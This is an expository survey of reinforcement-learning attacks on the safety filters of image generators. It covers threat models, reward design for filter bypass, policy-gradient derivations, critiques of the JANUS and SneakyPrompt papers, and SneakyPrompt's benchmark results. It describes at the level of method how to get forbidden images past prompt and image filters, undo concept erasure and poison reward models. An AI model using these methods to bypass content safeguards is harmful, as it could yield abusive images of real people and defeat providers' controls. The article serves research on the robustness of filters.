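# Reinforcement-learning attacks that steer the outputs of generative image models

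## How image generators work and what reinforcement learning adds

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. OpenAI's customers alone create 4 billion images a week, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Companies that run such models forbid some images the models could produce, such as sexual images of real people. They enforce these rules partly with safety filters, which check the prompt or the finished image and can block the output.

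Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by receiving a score for each thing it tries. An attacker can use it against an image generator by sending an input, scoring the result, and shifting towards the inputs that scored better. The idea dates from May 2023, when *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first automated attack on image safety filters and used reinforcement learning to guide it.

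"Steering" here means using scored attempts to make a generator more likely to produce a chosen kind of image. The attempts may vary the prompt, the numbers inside the generator while it runs, or the scores that developers use to train it. Rewording a prompt twice and then stopping doesn't count. Steering isn't necessarily harmful, since developers also steer their own models to improve them.

### One image, from prompt to pixels

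Many current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Microsoft's Lens is a convenient example because the paper *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes its whole pipeline. Suppose a user types "a cat on a red chair".

A language model first rewrites the request as a longer, more specific description. The captions used to train Lens average about 109 words, so a six-word request looks little like them. A text encoder then turns the description into lists of numbers that carry its meaning. In Lens, the encoder is GPT-OSS, an open language model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

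The image starts as random noise, and a number called the seed determines that noise. Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* that with the usual deterministic sampling, the seed and the prompt together determine the image completely. If the prompt asks for a cat on a chair, a new seed gives a different cat on a different chair.

Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training them often took hundreds of GPU days. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the process into a compressed space, where an image is represented by a much shorter list of numbers called its latent code. Lens starts with a noisy latent code and refines it in 20 denoising steps. Each step takes the current version and the encoded text and returns a slightly cleaner version. A decoder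 then expands the final latent code into pixels. Lens takes 3.15 seconds to generate a 1024 by 1024 pixel image on one Nvidia H100 chip.

The network can remove noise because developers trained it on images to which they had added noise themselves. In the standard form that Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, set out, a training image $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$ combine as

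$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that a large $t$ means almost pure noise. The network sees $x_t$ and guesses $\epsilon$, and training reduces the squared error of the guess. A flow-matching model such as Lens mixes image and noise along a straight line and learns the direction from one to the other, but it too generates by starting from noise and refining it in steps.

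The text influences every step. Latent diffusion models use a calculation called cross-attention, which *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) says determines which parts of the description influence which regions of the image. This is roughly how a prompt for a red chair and a cat produces a red chair and not a red cat. Lens processes the text and image numbers together in each of its 48 blocks, which serves the same purpose.

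### Two other kinds of generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, produces an image from a latent code in a single pass. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. A GAN has no denoising steps, so someone who wants to steer a trained one mainly changes the latent code.

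An autoregressive image model builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, much as a language model builds a sentence. OpenAI (2025) explained at the release of GPT-4o's image generator that it is of this type, whereas the company's earlier DALL·E was a diffusion model. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to change the intermediate steps, but less to an attacker who only sends prompts and looks at the pictures.

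### Where people can intervene

Each stage gives someone a way to influence the image, and at most of them a provider can place a safeguard.

| Stage | What someone could change | What a provider can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Images, captions, or the scores used in later fine-tuning | Filter the training images; alter the model so that it no longer produces a given kind of content (concept erasure) |
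| Prompt | The wording | Refuse through a chat model; run a prompt filter |
| Text encoding | The numbers that represent the prompt | Remove the components associated with blocked content |
| Seed and starting noise | The choice of seed, or the noise itself | Keep the choice out of users' hands |
| Denoising steps | The intermediate latent codes | Push each step away from blocked content |
| Finished image | Details that an image filter relies on | Run an image filter before showing the picture |

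Customers of a commercial service can usually control only the prompt, and sometimes an image they upload for editing. The entries in the middle rows of the table mostly require a copy of the model.

The Lens team used a classifier to remove sexual and similar images from its training data. According to Yang and colleagues, the original Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, came with a filter that compares each finished image with 17 stored concepts and blocks close matches. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) observe that most safeguards act before or after generation while attacks can enter at any stage, so they trained a safety policy that acts on the denoising steps.

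Large providers combine several checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that checks each request before generation, and a monitor that examines the generator's text and image inputs and then the picture it produces. OpenAI tested the system on prompts its staff had designed to produce forbidden images. With the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model, 77.0% of the prompts led to an acceptable picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that a user would have seen.

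The results varied a lot by subject. For sexual content, the checks blocked 89.1% of prompts, and only 10.4% produced an acceptable picture. For hateful content, the checks blocked just 11.9%, and 87.7% produced an acceptable picture, perhaps because the model softened the requests or because the prompts were weak.

OpenAI notes that these results apply to a fixed set of test prompts. An attacker that uses reinforcement learning changes its next prompt after a refusal, so the rate against such an attacker could be considerably higher than 1.09%.

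### A learner that tries descriptions

Suppose someone wants a picture of a grey cat asleep on a red chair, seen from above. A program chooses one of three descriptions to send to an image generator, and a second program scores the resulting image from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the picture the person wants. Choosing a description is an *action*, and the score is the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule for choosing. At the start, it gives each description a probability of one third.

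This is a *bandit* problem, in which the learner makes one choice, receives the reward at once, and faces the same choice again next time. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler has to find out which lever pays best. Because seeds vary, a good description can produce a bad picture, and a learner that settles on one option too early may never find the best one.

A *policy gradient* method makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Suppose the learner picks the second description and earns a reward of 0.9, above its average so far of 0.5. With a common form of policy and a step size of 1, this raises the second description's probability from 33% to about 43% and lowers the other two to about 29% each. Over many tries, the updates concentrate the policy on the descriptions that score well.

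The learner can instead write its own description, one word at a time. The best next word then depends on the words already written, which are the *state*. This makes the problem a sequence of decisions, called a Markov decision process.

Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, built such a learner for a harmless purpose some months before the first attack. Their system, Promptist, is a small language model that rewrites a user's prompt so that Stable Diffusion returns a more attractive picture. The state is the user's text plus what the model has written so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. The model receives a reward only after the finished prompt has been used to generate images. The reward combines a program's estimate of how attractive the images are with a penalty that applies only when they stray too far from the original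 request.

On prompts from real users, the average attractiveness score rose from 5.47 to 6.26, compared with 5.87 for prompts that people had improved by hand. The score for relevance to the original request fell from 0.28 to 0.26. The team had first trained the model on human examples, and reinforcement learning increased the gain from that stage by 24% on user prompts and by 71% on image captions of a kind absent from the examples. The same method could use a reward other than attractiveness. For example, rewarding prompts whose images show a cat and pass a filter meant to block cats would give the outline of an attack on that filter.

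### Learning without gradients

Anyone who has a model's parameters can compute a gradient, which shows how to adjust each input number to raise the score. An outsider attacking a commercial service can't do this because they have only black-box access, which means they see the returned images or refusals but never the parameters. Prompts and refusals also make gradients hard to use, since a word like "cat" can't be adjusted slightly the way a number can, and a yes-or-no refusal doesn't show whether a small change helped.

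Policy gradient methods avoid the problem. Write $\pi_\theta(a)$ for the probability that the learner, whose own parameters are $\theta$, takes action $a$, and $R(a)$ for the reward. The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) R(a)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a R(a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[ R(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) \big]$$

Reinforcement learning requires differentiating only the learner's own policy. The reward enters as a number, which can come from a neural network, a website or a person. Ma and colleagues list this ability to work with non-differentiable or sparse rewards among the main reasons to use reinforcement learning on diffusion models.

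Reinforcement learning needs many queries, or requests to the target, because each try gives only a noisy signal and a batch in which every try fails equally gives none. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, then $G$ tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, a formula that Zhang and Liu use in analysing ordinary fine-tuning. In batches of 24, about 1.5% contain no success if each try has a 16% chance of succeeding, and 79% contain none if the chance is 1%. The same arithmetic applies to an attacker facing a strict filter, so a reward that gives partial credit for near misses can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

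Other methods, including random search, also work without gradients. A successful attack therefore shows that the target is vulnerable, but showing that reinforcement learning helped requires a comparison with simpler searches that use the same number of queries.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning can also act inside the generator. The simplest version treats the whole image as one action taken in response to the prompt. This is hard to do with a diffusion model because a policy gradient needs the probability of the chosen action, and computing the exact probability that the model assigns to a finished image is impractical.

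Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. The state is the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current noisy image $x_t$. The action is the next, less noisy version $x_{t-1}$, and the policy is the diffusion model itself. Every step earns zero except the last, which earns the score $r(x_0, c)$ of the finished picture. Each step draws from a normal distribution whose centre the network computes, so its probability is easy to write down exactly, and the gradient becomes

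$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c) \right]$$

Flow-matching models usually sample deterministically, which leaves the learner nothing to explore. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, trace most current work to Flow-GRPO, which adds randomness to each sampling step. The method generates a group of images for the same prompt and weights each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If one image in four scores 1 and the rest score 0, the successful one gets a weight of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6.

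Every step in generating a given image receives the same weight, although early steps determine the layout and late ones fill in the details. Some later methods estimate the finished image partway through and score that estimate, to credit the steps that improved it.

### Ordinary fine-tuning for quality and preference

Most people who apply these methods to image models are trying to improve them. Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers on Flow-GRPO and its relatives since mid-2025. The rewards vary widely. Black and colleagues trained one model to produce images that compress into small files, which a prompt cannot request because captions almost never mention compressibility. They trained another to score well on a predictor of image attractiveness built from 176,000 human ratings. For a third, they had a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, describe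 each picture, and they rewarded descriptions that matched the prompt.

To capture people's preferences, developers often collect comparisons instead of ratings. A person sees images A and B for the same prompt and picks one. Developers then fit a reward model $r$ so that the probability of choosing A is $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The generator trains on the fitted scores, so it inherits any errors in the comparisons.

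Lens received this kind of tuning over 180 training steps, using about 207,000 generated images in all. At each step, the model generated 24 images for each of 48 prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini scored them against written criteria.

A generator tuned this way improves at whatever the judge measures, which may not be what the developers intended. When the score rises while the pictures get worse, researchers call it reward hacking. The common precaution is to penalize the model for drifting too far from the original, and Zhang and Liu give an example. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the judge's detector classed as a teddy bear and marked wrong. Flow-GRPO with the penalty kept drawing the toy, while a version without the penalty switched to the kind of bear the judge accepted, always in one pale style.

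Training can contribute less than the rise in a model's score suggests. Flow-GRPO raised this model's score on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, colours and arrangements, from 0.63 to 0.95. To see how much of that gain was possible without training, Zhang and Liu drew several images from the untuned model and let the same judge choose among them. Choosing from eight images achieved 90% of the gain on five of the test's six skills, but only 41% on spatial relations, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella. For 31 of the 100 spatial prompts, the untuned model failed in all 32 tries, while the tuned model succeeded 93% of the time.

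Much the same is probably true of attacks. If a generator already produces the forbidden image occasionally, an attacker with enough queries can keep sampling until it appears, and learning mainly reduces the number of queries needed. Learning can help more when repeated sampling never succeeds, but a learner starting from that point also has the least reward to learn from.

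## Threat models and the attack stated as a learning problem

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change, what they can observe and what they are trying to achieve. A success rate means little without one, since an attack that needs thousands of requests exposes a different weakness from one that succeeds on the first. The threat model also limits what an attacker can learn, because learning requires a reward and the attacker can compute one only from what the service returns.

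### What the attacker can change

Almost every attacker controls the prompt. Editing services also accept a picture, which gives the attacker a second input. *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (2025) describes an attack on inpainting models, which redraw part of an uploaded picture. The attack alters the picture and uses one fixed prompt for each category of content. A filter that checks only prompts will miss the attack if the prompt looks innocent.

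Changing the latent code or the denoising steps usually requires a copy of the model. Other attackers corrupt the training data and never send a prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists control of training data among an attacker's possible capabilities and notes that developers may gather human feedback from many people. Any of those people could submit false comparisons. The BadReward attack needs no false comparisons because it corrupts a reward model by altering the images in its training data.

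NIST also lists query access, control of documents that a model reads while running, and control of the model's parameters. Someone who controls the parameters because they run an open model on their own computer can delete most filters, so attacks on filters matter mostly for hosted services. Attacks on concept erasure matter for open models too, because the safeguard is part of the parameters and there is no separate filter to delete.

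### What the attacker can see

Researchers usually describe access as white-box, gray-box or black-box, but they don't agree on what the last two mean. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan et al., 2025) defines a gray-box attacker as one who extracts the partly denoised image at each step. In *GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2025), a gray-box attacker sees the finished image even when the filter blocks it, and a black-box attacker can only transfer prompts developed elsewhere. *JANUS* (Zheng, He et al., 2026) uses "black-box" for an attacker who queries the target throughout the attack and receives images or refusals. A "black-box" success rate can therefore come from an attack that queried the target thousands of times or not at all, so it is safer to ask what the attacker could score.

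| What comes back | What the attacker can score |
|---|---|
| Everything, including parameters | Any quantity, along with its gradient |
| Every image, even blocked ones | The content of every attempt and, separately, whether it passed |
| An image or a refusal | The content of attempts that pass; for the rest, only the fact of refusal |
| Nothing before the final attack | Attempts on a surrogate model only |

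The "image or refusal" setting is the usual one for hosted services. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) formally defines it as one where a query returns either an image or a notice that the prompt isn't permitted. The attacker may also run a separate program that scores how well an image matches a text.

The attacker needs that program because the filter withholds the image that the plain, forbidden request would have produced. Comparing the returned image with that one would be the natural test of success. Yang and colleagues instead compare the returned image with the words of the forbidden request. They also assume that the attacker has a local text encoder, which may or may not be the one the service uses.

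In a transfer attack, the learning happens entirely on a surrogate model. Under the strict definition in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which studies image classifiers, the attacker has full access to the surrogate and doesn't query the target while developing the attack. The choice of surrogate can matter a lot. In the inpainting tests, altered pictures developed on Stable Diffusion transferred fairly well to Kandinsky, another family of models, while those developed on Kandinsky 2.2 transferred less well to other models. An attack may therefore fail to transfer because the surrogate was poor rather than because the target is strong.

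Some black-box attackers don't learn. *CollageAttack* (2026) specifies an attacker who builds a prompt by a fixed procedure and sends it once, without feedback. This falls outside steering as defined here, but it is a useful baseline because a learning attack's extra queries are justified only if it outperforms a single fixed attempt.

Querying the generator costs money and gives the provider a chance to notice the attack. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) therefore includes the query budget in the threat model. An attacker can save queries by reusing a successful prompt, but Yang and colleagues warn that it may fail the next time because the generator starts from different noise.

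### What the attacker wants

Most attackers in this literature want content that a service blocks, a goal that NIST calls misuse enablement. Others want a concept that developers have erased from the model. *SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this second case as a contest between an adversary, who can only send prompts, and a "model governor", who has full access to the model. The governor has to keep the concept from returning without degrading the images that ordinary prompts produce. If erasure is the only safeguard, the adversary has no filter to pass, and the reward can simply be a detector's score for the erased concept.

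An attacker might instead want one particular picture, such as a near-copy of a certain photograph of a cat. The reward is then the similarity between the generated image and the target. A hidden trigger requires a more complicated reward, which must cover the model's behaviour both with and without the trigger. The attacker corrupts training so that a chosen word produces a chosen result, but the model also has to behave normally when the word is absent, or the developers will notice.

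### The common objective

Most of these goals fit one formula. Write $g$ for the goal, $\pi_\theta(p \mid g)$ for the probability that the attacker's policy sends prompt $p$, and $y$ for the image that the generator $M$ returns. The attacker wants to maximise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g),\; y \sim M(p)}\big[ R(p, y) \big]$$

For other attacks, $p$ can stand for an input picture, a latent code or corrupted training data. When the goal is blocked content, let $C(p,y)$ be 1 if the attempt passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't, and let $s(y,g)$ measure from 0 to 1 how closely the image matches the goal. The two usual ways of combining them are a weighted sum and a product:

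$$R = w_1\, C + w_2\, s \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = C \cdot s$$

Suppose a filter blocks cats and the attacker wants a cat on a red chair. The scores below are invented, and each part of the sum has a weight of 0.5.

| Attempt | Passes? | Similarity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for an empty red chair | Yes | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Asks plainly for the cat | No | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Passes and shows a cat | Yes | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

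If the reward depends only on passing the filter, an empty chair that passes earns as much as a cat that passes. Empty chairs get past the filter much more easily, so the learner will probably produce those. Rewarding only similarity pushes the learner toward the plain request, which the filter always blocks.

Both failures have been measured. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to write prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and rewarded it only for how harmful the images were. Its violent images averaged 0.986 on their harm score, but none of its prompts both passed the filters and produced such an image. A rival system, ART, is designed to write innocent-looking prompts and had the opposite problem. On the commercial service leonardo.ai, 89% of its prompts in the nudity category passed the filters, but only 6% passed and produced an image above the harm threshold.

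*Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026) reports that blind changes to a prompt sometimes get past a filter but lose the intended meaning. In its weighted reward, a larger weight on similarity improved the match and slightly lowered the rate of passing. If the weights in such a sum are extreme, a learner can settle on a prompt that never gets through. With a weight of 0.9 on similarity and 0.1 on passing, the blocked plain request for a cat scores 0.81, while the attempt that works scores 0.64.

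The product avoids this, but it gives zero reward for every refusal, so a learner facing a strict filter may receive only zeros. The sum can reward near misses, but only if the attacker sees blocked images, since a bare refusal leaves no image to score. Yang and colleagues use similarity as the reward when an attempt passes and a small penalty when it doesn't, with the penalty growing as the search continues.

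Similarity is also a coarse measure, since an image of a dog on a red chair may score nearly as well as an image of a cat on one. Zheng and colleagues therefore count an attempt as successful only if it passes the filter, the image resembles the request, and a separate detector finds the forbidden content in the image.

The definition of success also excludes plain requests that the filter wrongly allows. Yang and colleagues call a prompt adversarial only relative to another prompt that the filter blocks. If a filter meant to block pictures of cats allows a plain request for one, the user gets the forbidden picture, but this doesn't count as an attack because there was no blocked prompt to get around. The attack success rate can therefore be low even when the filter misses many plain requests.

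### One update, worked through

Suppose an attacker has three candidate descriptions of the cat and gives each a preference score $\theta_i$, starting at zero. The policy turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2}+e^{\theta_3}}$$

so each candidate starts at 1/3. The attacker samples the first candidate, it passes, and the image earns a reward of 0.3. The baseline $b$, a running estimate of the usual reward, is 0.1. With learning rate $\eta$, the policy-gradient rule for a sampled candidate $a$ is

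$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,(R-b)\,(\mathbb{1}[i=a]-\pi_i)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=a]$ is 1 for the sampled candidate and 0 for the others. The last bracket is the derivative of $\log \pi_a$ with respect to $\theta_i$.

The reward beat the baseline by 0.2. With a learning rate of 1, the first score rises by $0.2 \times 2/3 \approx 0.133$, and each of the others falls by $0.2 \times 1/3 \approx 0.067$. Putting the new scores into the softmax gives

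$$\pi_1 = \frac{e^{0.133}}{e^{0.133}+2e^{-0.067}} \approx \frac{1.143}{3.014} \approx 0.379$$

and about 0.310 for each of the other two.

If the attacker samples the first candidate again and the service refuses, the reward is 0, which is 0.1 below the baseline. The same rule then lowers the candidate's probability from 0.379 to about 0.357, so one refusal reverses almost half the gain.

The baseline keeps the learner from reinforcing poor attempts. Without it, any positive reward would make an image more likely, even a reward of 0.05 that is worse than usual. Subtracting the baseline doesn't bias the learning, because the probabilities always add up to 1. It follows that $\sum_a \pi_a \nabla \log \pi_a = \nabla \sum_a \pi_a = 0$, so a constant baseline adds nothing to the average update.

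### Searching again or learning from experience

The three probabilities in this example are useless for any other picture. An attacker who wants a hundred pictures this way has to run a hundred searches. The alternative is to train one policy that takes the goal as an input, over a collection $D$ of goals:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g),\; y \sim M(p)}\big[ R(p, y) \big]$$

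What such a policy learns from one goal can help with the next, including goals absent from its training.

*Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on image classifiers, which label pictures instead of making them. The attacker wants a classifier to mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Most earlier methods start from scratch on each picture. Here, the state is the current picture, its true label and the classifier's output. An action slightly changes a few pixel values, and the reward is the resulting fall in the classifier's confidence in the true label. In one version the total change has a fixed limit, and in another the reward penalises larger changes.

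The team attacked three classifiers on two standard sets of small images, one of everyday objects and one of house numbers. During training, the attack success rate rose by up to 13.2%, and the average number of queries per successful attack fell by up to 16.9%. The agents succeeded about as often on images held back from training as on the training images, so what they had learned generalized to new images.

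The comparison with older methods is less clear. The headline result is a 17% higher success rate with 31% fewer queries than the best competitor, a random search called Square Attack. That result comes from the version without a fixed limit, which changed the pictures more in that test, with an average distortion of 0.42 against 0.30 for Square Attack. The version with the fixed limit matched Square Attack's distortion and succeeded on 60% of pictures against 48%, using 255 queries against 273. Across all six combinations of classifier and dataset, its success rate was 3 to 12 percentage points higher than Square Attack's in four and 3 points lower in the other two.

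These query counts also exclude training. If training took 100,000 queries (an invented figure), saving 18 queries per successful attack would offset them only after about 5,600 successes. The attacker might avoid this by training on a surrogate, without querying the target, or might care more about the higher success rate. Still, a trained policy mostly suits someone who plans many attacks.

The classifiers in these experiments also returned a probability for every label, so the agent could measure whether each small change had helped. An image service that returns only a refusal gives an attacker much less information. The study makes it plausible that experience would also help an attacker of image generators, but its figures can't be used to estimate how much.

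### Whether a filter must leave a gap

Yang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why filters fail. A text encoder places each prompt at a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and a filter divides that space into blocked and allowed parts. Prompts that mean roughly the same as the target form a small ball around it. They argue that the filter's boundary cuts through this ball, so some prompts keep the meaning and still land on the allowed side. They suggest that even a filter that checks images has an equivalent boundary in the text space. They illustrate this intuition with a drawing but don't prove it.

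The argument does not hold for every filter. Suppose every prompt that yields a cat lies in a ball of radius 1 around "cat", and the filter blocks everything in a ball of radius 1.5 around the same word. The filter then blocks every cat prompt, but it also refuses prompts between 1 and 1.5, which might ask for lions or toy animals. One of the filter types that Yang and colleagues describe blocks everything in a ball around listed words, so whether it leaves a gap depends on which ball is larger. The argument does support a trade-off. Because meanings have no sharp edge, a filter that seldom refuses harmless requests will probably miss some harmful ones.

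Prompts also consist of words, so only scattered points in the space correspond to anything a person can type, and the allowed part of the ball may contain none of them. With image filters, randomness helps the attacker, because the picture depends on the seed and the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time. Each prompt therefore has a probability of passing, with no fixed boundary between prompts that pass and prompts that fail, and an attacker may need only one picture to get through. In neither case can a provider work out from the geometry how many queries it takes to find a prompt that works, which is what the provider most needs to know.

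*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a theorem about a related problem, filtering prompts to language models. For any model that meets the theorem's conditions, there exist a modified model and a source of adversarial prompts to which the modified model responds almost exactly as the original would respond to harmful prompts. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these adversarial prompts from ordinary ones.

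The theorem relies on the filter having far less computing time than the model, and it doesn't need a geometric argument about balls and boundaries. However, it shows only that such a modified model can exist, not that any given commercial model is vulnerable. It also covers only filters that read prompts, so it doesn't apply to a provider that inspects the finished image.

### JANUS's bound on preserved meaning

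Zheng and colleagues make a different theoretical claim, that the design of JANUS guarantees that its prompts keep the target's meaning. The method builds two probability distributions over prompts. One, $N_t$, centres on the target prompt. The other, $N_c$, centres on a "clean" version with the blocked words removed, which in the cat example would leave something like "asleep on a red chair". The learner then adjusts a single number $\alpha$, the share of prompts that come from $N_t$:

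$$p_\alpha = \alpha N_t + (1-\alpha) N_c$$

Let $S(p)$ be the similarity between the encoded prompt $p$ and the encoded target, with an average of $s_t$ under $N_t$ and $s_c$ under $N_c$. The bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim p_\alpha}[S(p)] = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha) s_c \;\ge\; \min(s_t, s_c)$$

This is correct, but it means only that the average of a mixture lies between the averages of its parts. For example, the average height of two school classes combined can't be below that of the class with the lower average. The proof doesn't depend on language, filters or images. The exact average in the middle of the line is more informative than the bound.

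Whether meaning survives depends on how large $s_t$ and $s_c$ are. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, an even mixture averages 0.6, but the bound guarantees only 0.3. Another part of the appendix assumes that both distributions are centred close to the target and concludes that the mixture is too, which nearly assumes the result. The clean prompt lacks the word the attacker cares about. If it still scores as highly similar, the score is barely sensitive to whether there is a cat, and if it scores low, the bound guarantees little. The score also compares only texts, so the bound doesn't cover the image.

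The main text also states the bound in the wrong notation. It uses the symbol $\mathcal{L}$, which the paper has just defined as a loss equal to 1 minus the similarity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[\mathcal{L}] \ge \min\big(\mathbb{E}_{N_t}[\mathcal{L}],\, \mathbb{E}_{N_c}[\mathcal{L}]\big)$$

With the numbers above, the losses are 0.1 and 0.7, and the formula implies only that the mixture's loss is at least 0.1. Guaranteeing that meaning is preserved requires an upper bound, $\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[\mathcal{L}] \le \max(\cdot,\cdot)$, which holds for the same reason. The appendix states the bound correctly in terms of similarity, so this looks like a slip in notation and doesn't affect how the attack runs.

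The appendix also argues that the two-part mixture preserves meaning better than any single-peaked distribution covering both regions, because the mixture is less spread out. But in the appendix's formula, the mixture's spread includes a term that grows with the squared distance between the two centres, as the single distribution's does. Under the proof's approximation, a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the mixture would preserve meaning equally well.

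The weakness of the bound matters because Zheng and colleagues rely on it to leave similarity out of the reward. Their learner maximises the average of

$$R(p) = C \cdot h - \log p_\alpha(p)$$

where $h$ is a detector's score for forbidden content and the last term rewards variety. A prompt that passes and yields a forbidden picture of something else entirely can earn full marks on the first term.

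The expected value of $C \cdot h$ under the mixture is also linear in $\alpha$, so it is always highest at one end, where all the prompts come from a single distribution. In the paper's equations, an intermediate mix can therefore be best only because of the variety term, although the paper compares the mixture to waves that reinforce each other.

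## Experiments that search for one prompt at a time

The simplest attacks search for a single prompt that makes the model produce one blocked picture, then start over for the next. Researchers mostly test these attacks on open image models that run on their own computers, behind filters they installed. This lets them count every query and swap filters.

### SneakyPrompt

SneakyPrompt was the first of these attacks, in 2023, and later papers still use it as a standard rival. Suppose a filter blocks pictures of cats. The program finds the words most likely to trigger the filter, here "cat", and replaces them with other fragments of text. The policy is a small recurrent neural network, a type of network that handles a sequence one item at a time. It picks the fragments $c_1, \dots, c_k$ in order, so the probability of the whole replacement $C$ is

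$$P(C) = P(c_1)\prod_{j=2}^{k} P(c_j \mid c_1, \dots, c_{j-1})$$

Even a single word has trillions of possible replacements, too many for a program to keep a separate score for each, so the network scores one fragment at a time.

After each query, Yang and colleagues take one training step to reduce the loss $-r \ln P(C)$. The reward $r$ is the image's similarity to the request if the prompt passes, and a penalty if it doesn't. The loss has no baseline, so a prompt that passes becomes more likely even if its image is a poor match. The penalty on query $q$ is $q/(10Q)$, where $Q$ is the maximum number of queries. With the team's limit of 60, the penalty for a refusal on the first query is less than 0.002, whereas the prompts that the search finally returned scored about 0.28 for similarity. The learner therefore learns mostly from prompts that pass.

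The team tested six filters on Stable Diffusion, one at a time. For five of them it used 200 requests for forbidden content, and for the sixth, which blocks cats and dogs, it used 100 requests for those animals. On average, 96.37% of the resulting prompts passed the filter, after 14.68 queries. Getting past a list of banned keywords took only 2.26 queries. The cat and dog filter took 17.25, and 99.43% of prompts passed it. Only 78.84% passed the largest filter, a text classifier with 67 million parameters.

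Yang and colleagues conclude that larger filters are more robust, but their evidence is weak. It comes from only six filters of different types, and the pattern isn't consistent among them. An image classifier with about 216,000 parameters took more queries to bypass than one with 2.3 million.

These figures first appeared in the May 2023 preprint. The version accepted for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy repeats them but defines the bypass rate differently. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues divide the number of prompts that pass and keep the forbidden content by the total number of queries. Taken literally, this definition can't produce the reported numbers, because a search that succeeds once in 9.51 queries would score about 11%, not 100%. The later version divides by the number of adversarial prompts, which is consistent with them, but it counts any prompt that passes,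 whatever the image shows.

Separate measurements suggest that most images kept the requested content. The images' average similarity to the original request ranged from 0.267 to 0.291 across the five filters for forbidden content, compared with 0.298 for images made from the plain requests with the filter removed.

The published version also reports how many plain requests each filter blocked. The filter that came with Stable Diffusion blocked 63%, so more than a third of the requests got through without an attack. The team also added a rule that rejects any prompt containing non-English words, and limited its search to common English words. These changes lowered the bypass rate against the text classifier to 73.61% and raised the average number of queries to about 17, but all the prompts still passed the other five filters.

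### What the learning added

To see whether reinforcement learning helped, Yang and colleagues ran six other methods against Stable Diffusion's own filter. Three are searches that change prompts the same way SneakyPrompt does but don't train a policy. Brute force picks replacements at random. Greedy search adds one fragment at a time, choosing whichever brings the text closest to the original request, and beam search does the same with several candidates at once. The other three, TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE, are older attacks that mislead text classifiers by changing words or letters.

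The table gives each method's image quality as an FID score, which measures how much two sets of images differ. Here, the score compares each method's images with images generated from the plain requests with no filter, and lower is better. The last column shows how often a prompt that had passed once passed again with new random noise.

| Method | Passed | Queries | FID | Passed on re-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
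| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 9.51 | 108 | 69% |
| TextFooler | 99.2% | 27.56 | 149 | 29% |
| TextBugger | 100% | 41.45 | 166 | 39% |
| BAE | 93.6% | 43.31 | 159 | 27% |
| Greedy search | 78.2% | 189 | 138 | 37% |
| Beam search | 87.4% | 405 | 133 | 46% |
| Brute force | 100% | 1,094 | 128 | 61% |

Getting past this filter once was easy, since four of the seven methods did it at least 99% of the time. SneakyPrompt's advantages were that it needed fewer queries, produced images closer to the request, and found prompts that still worked when reused.

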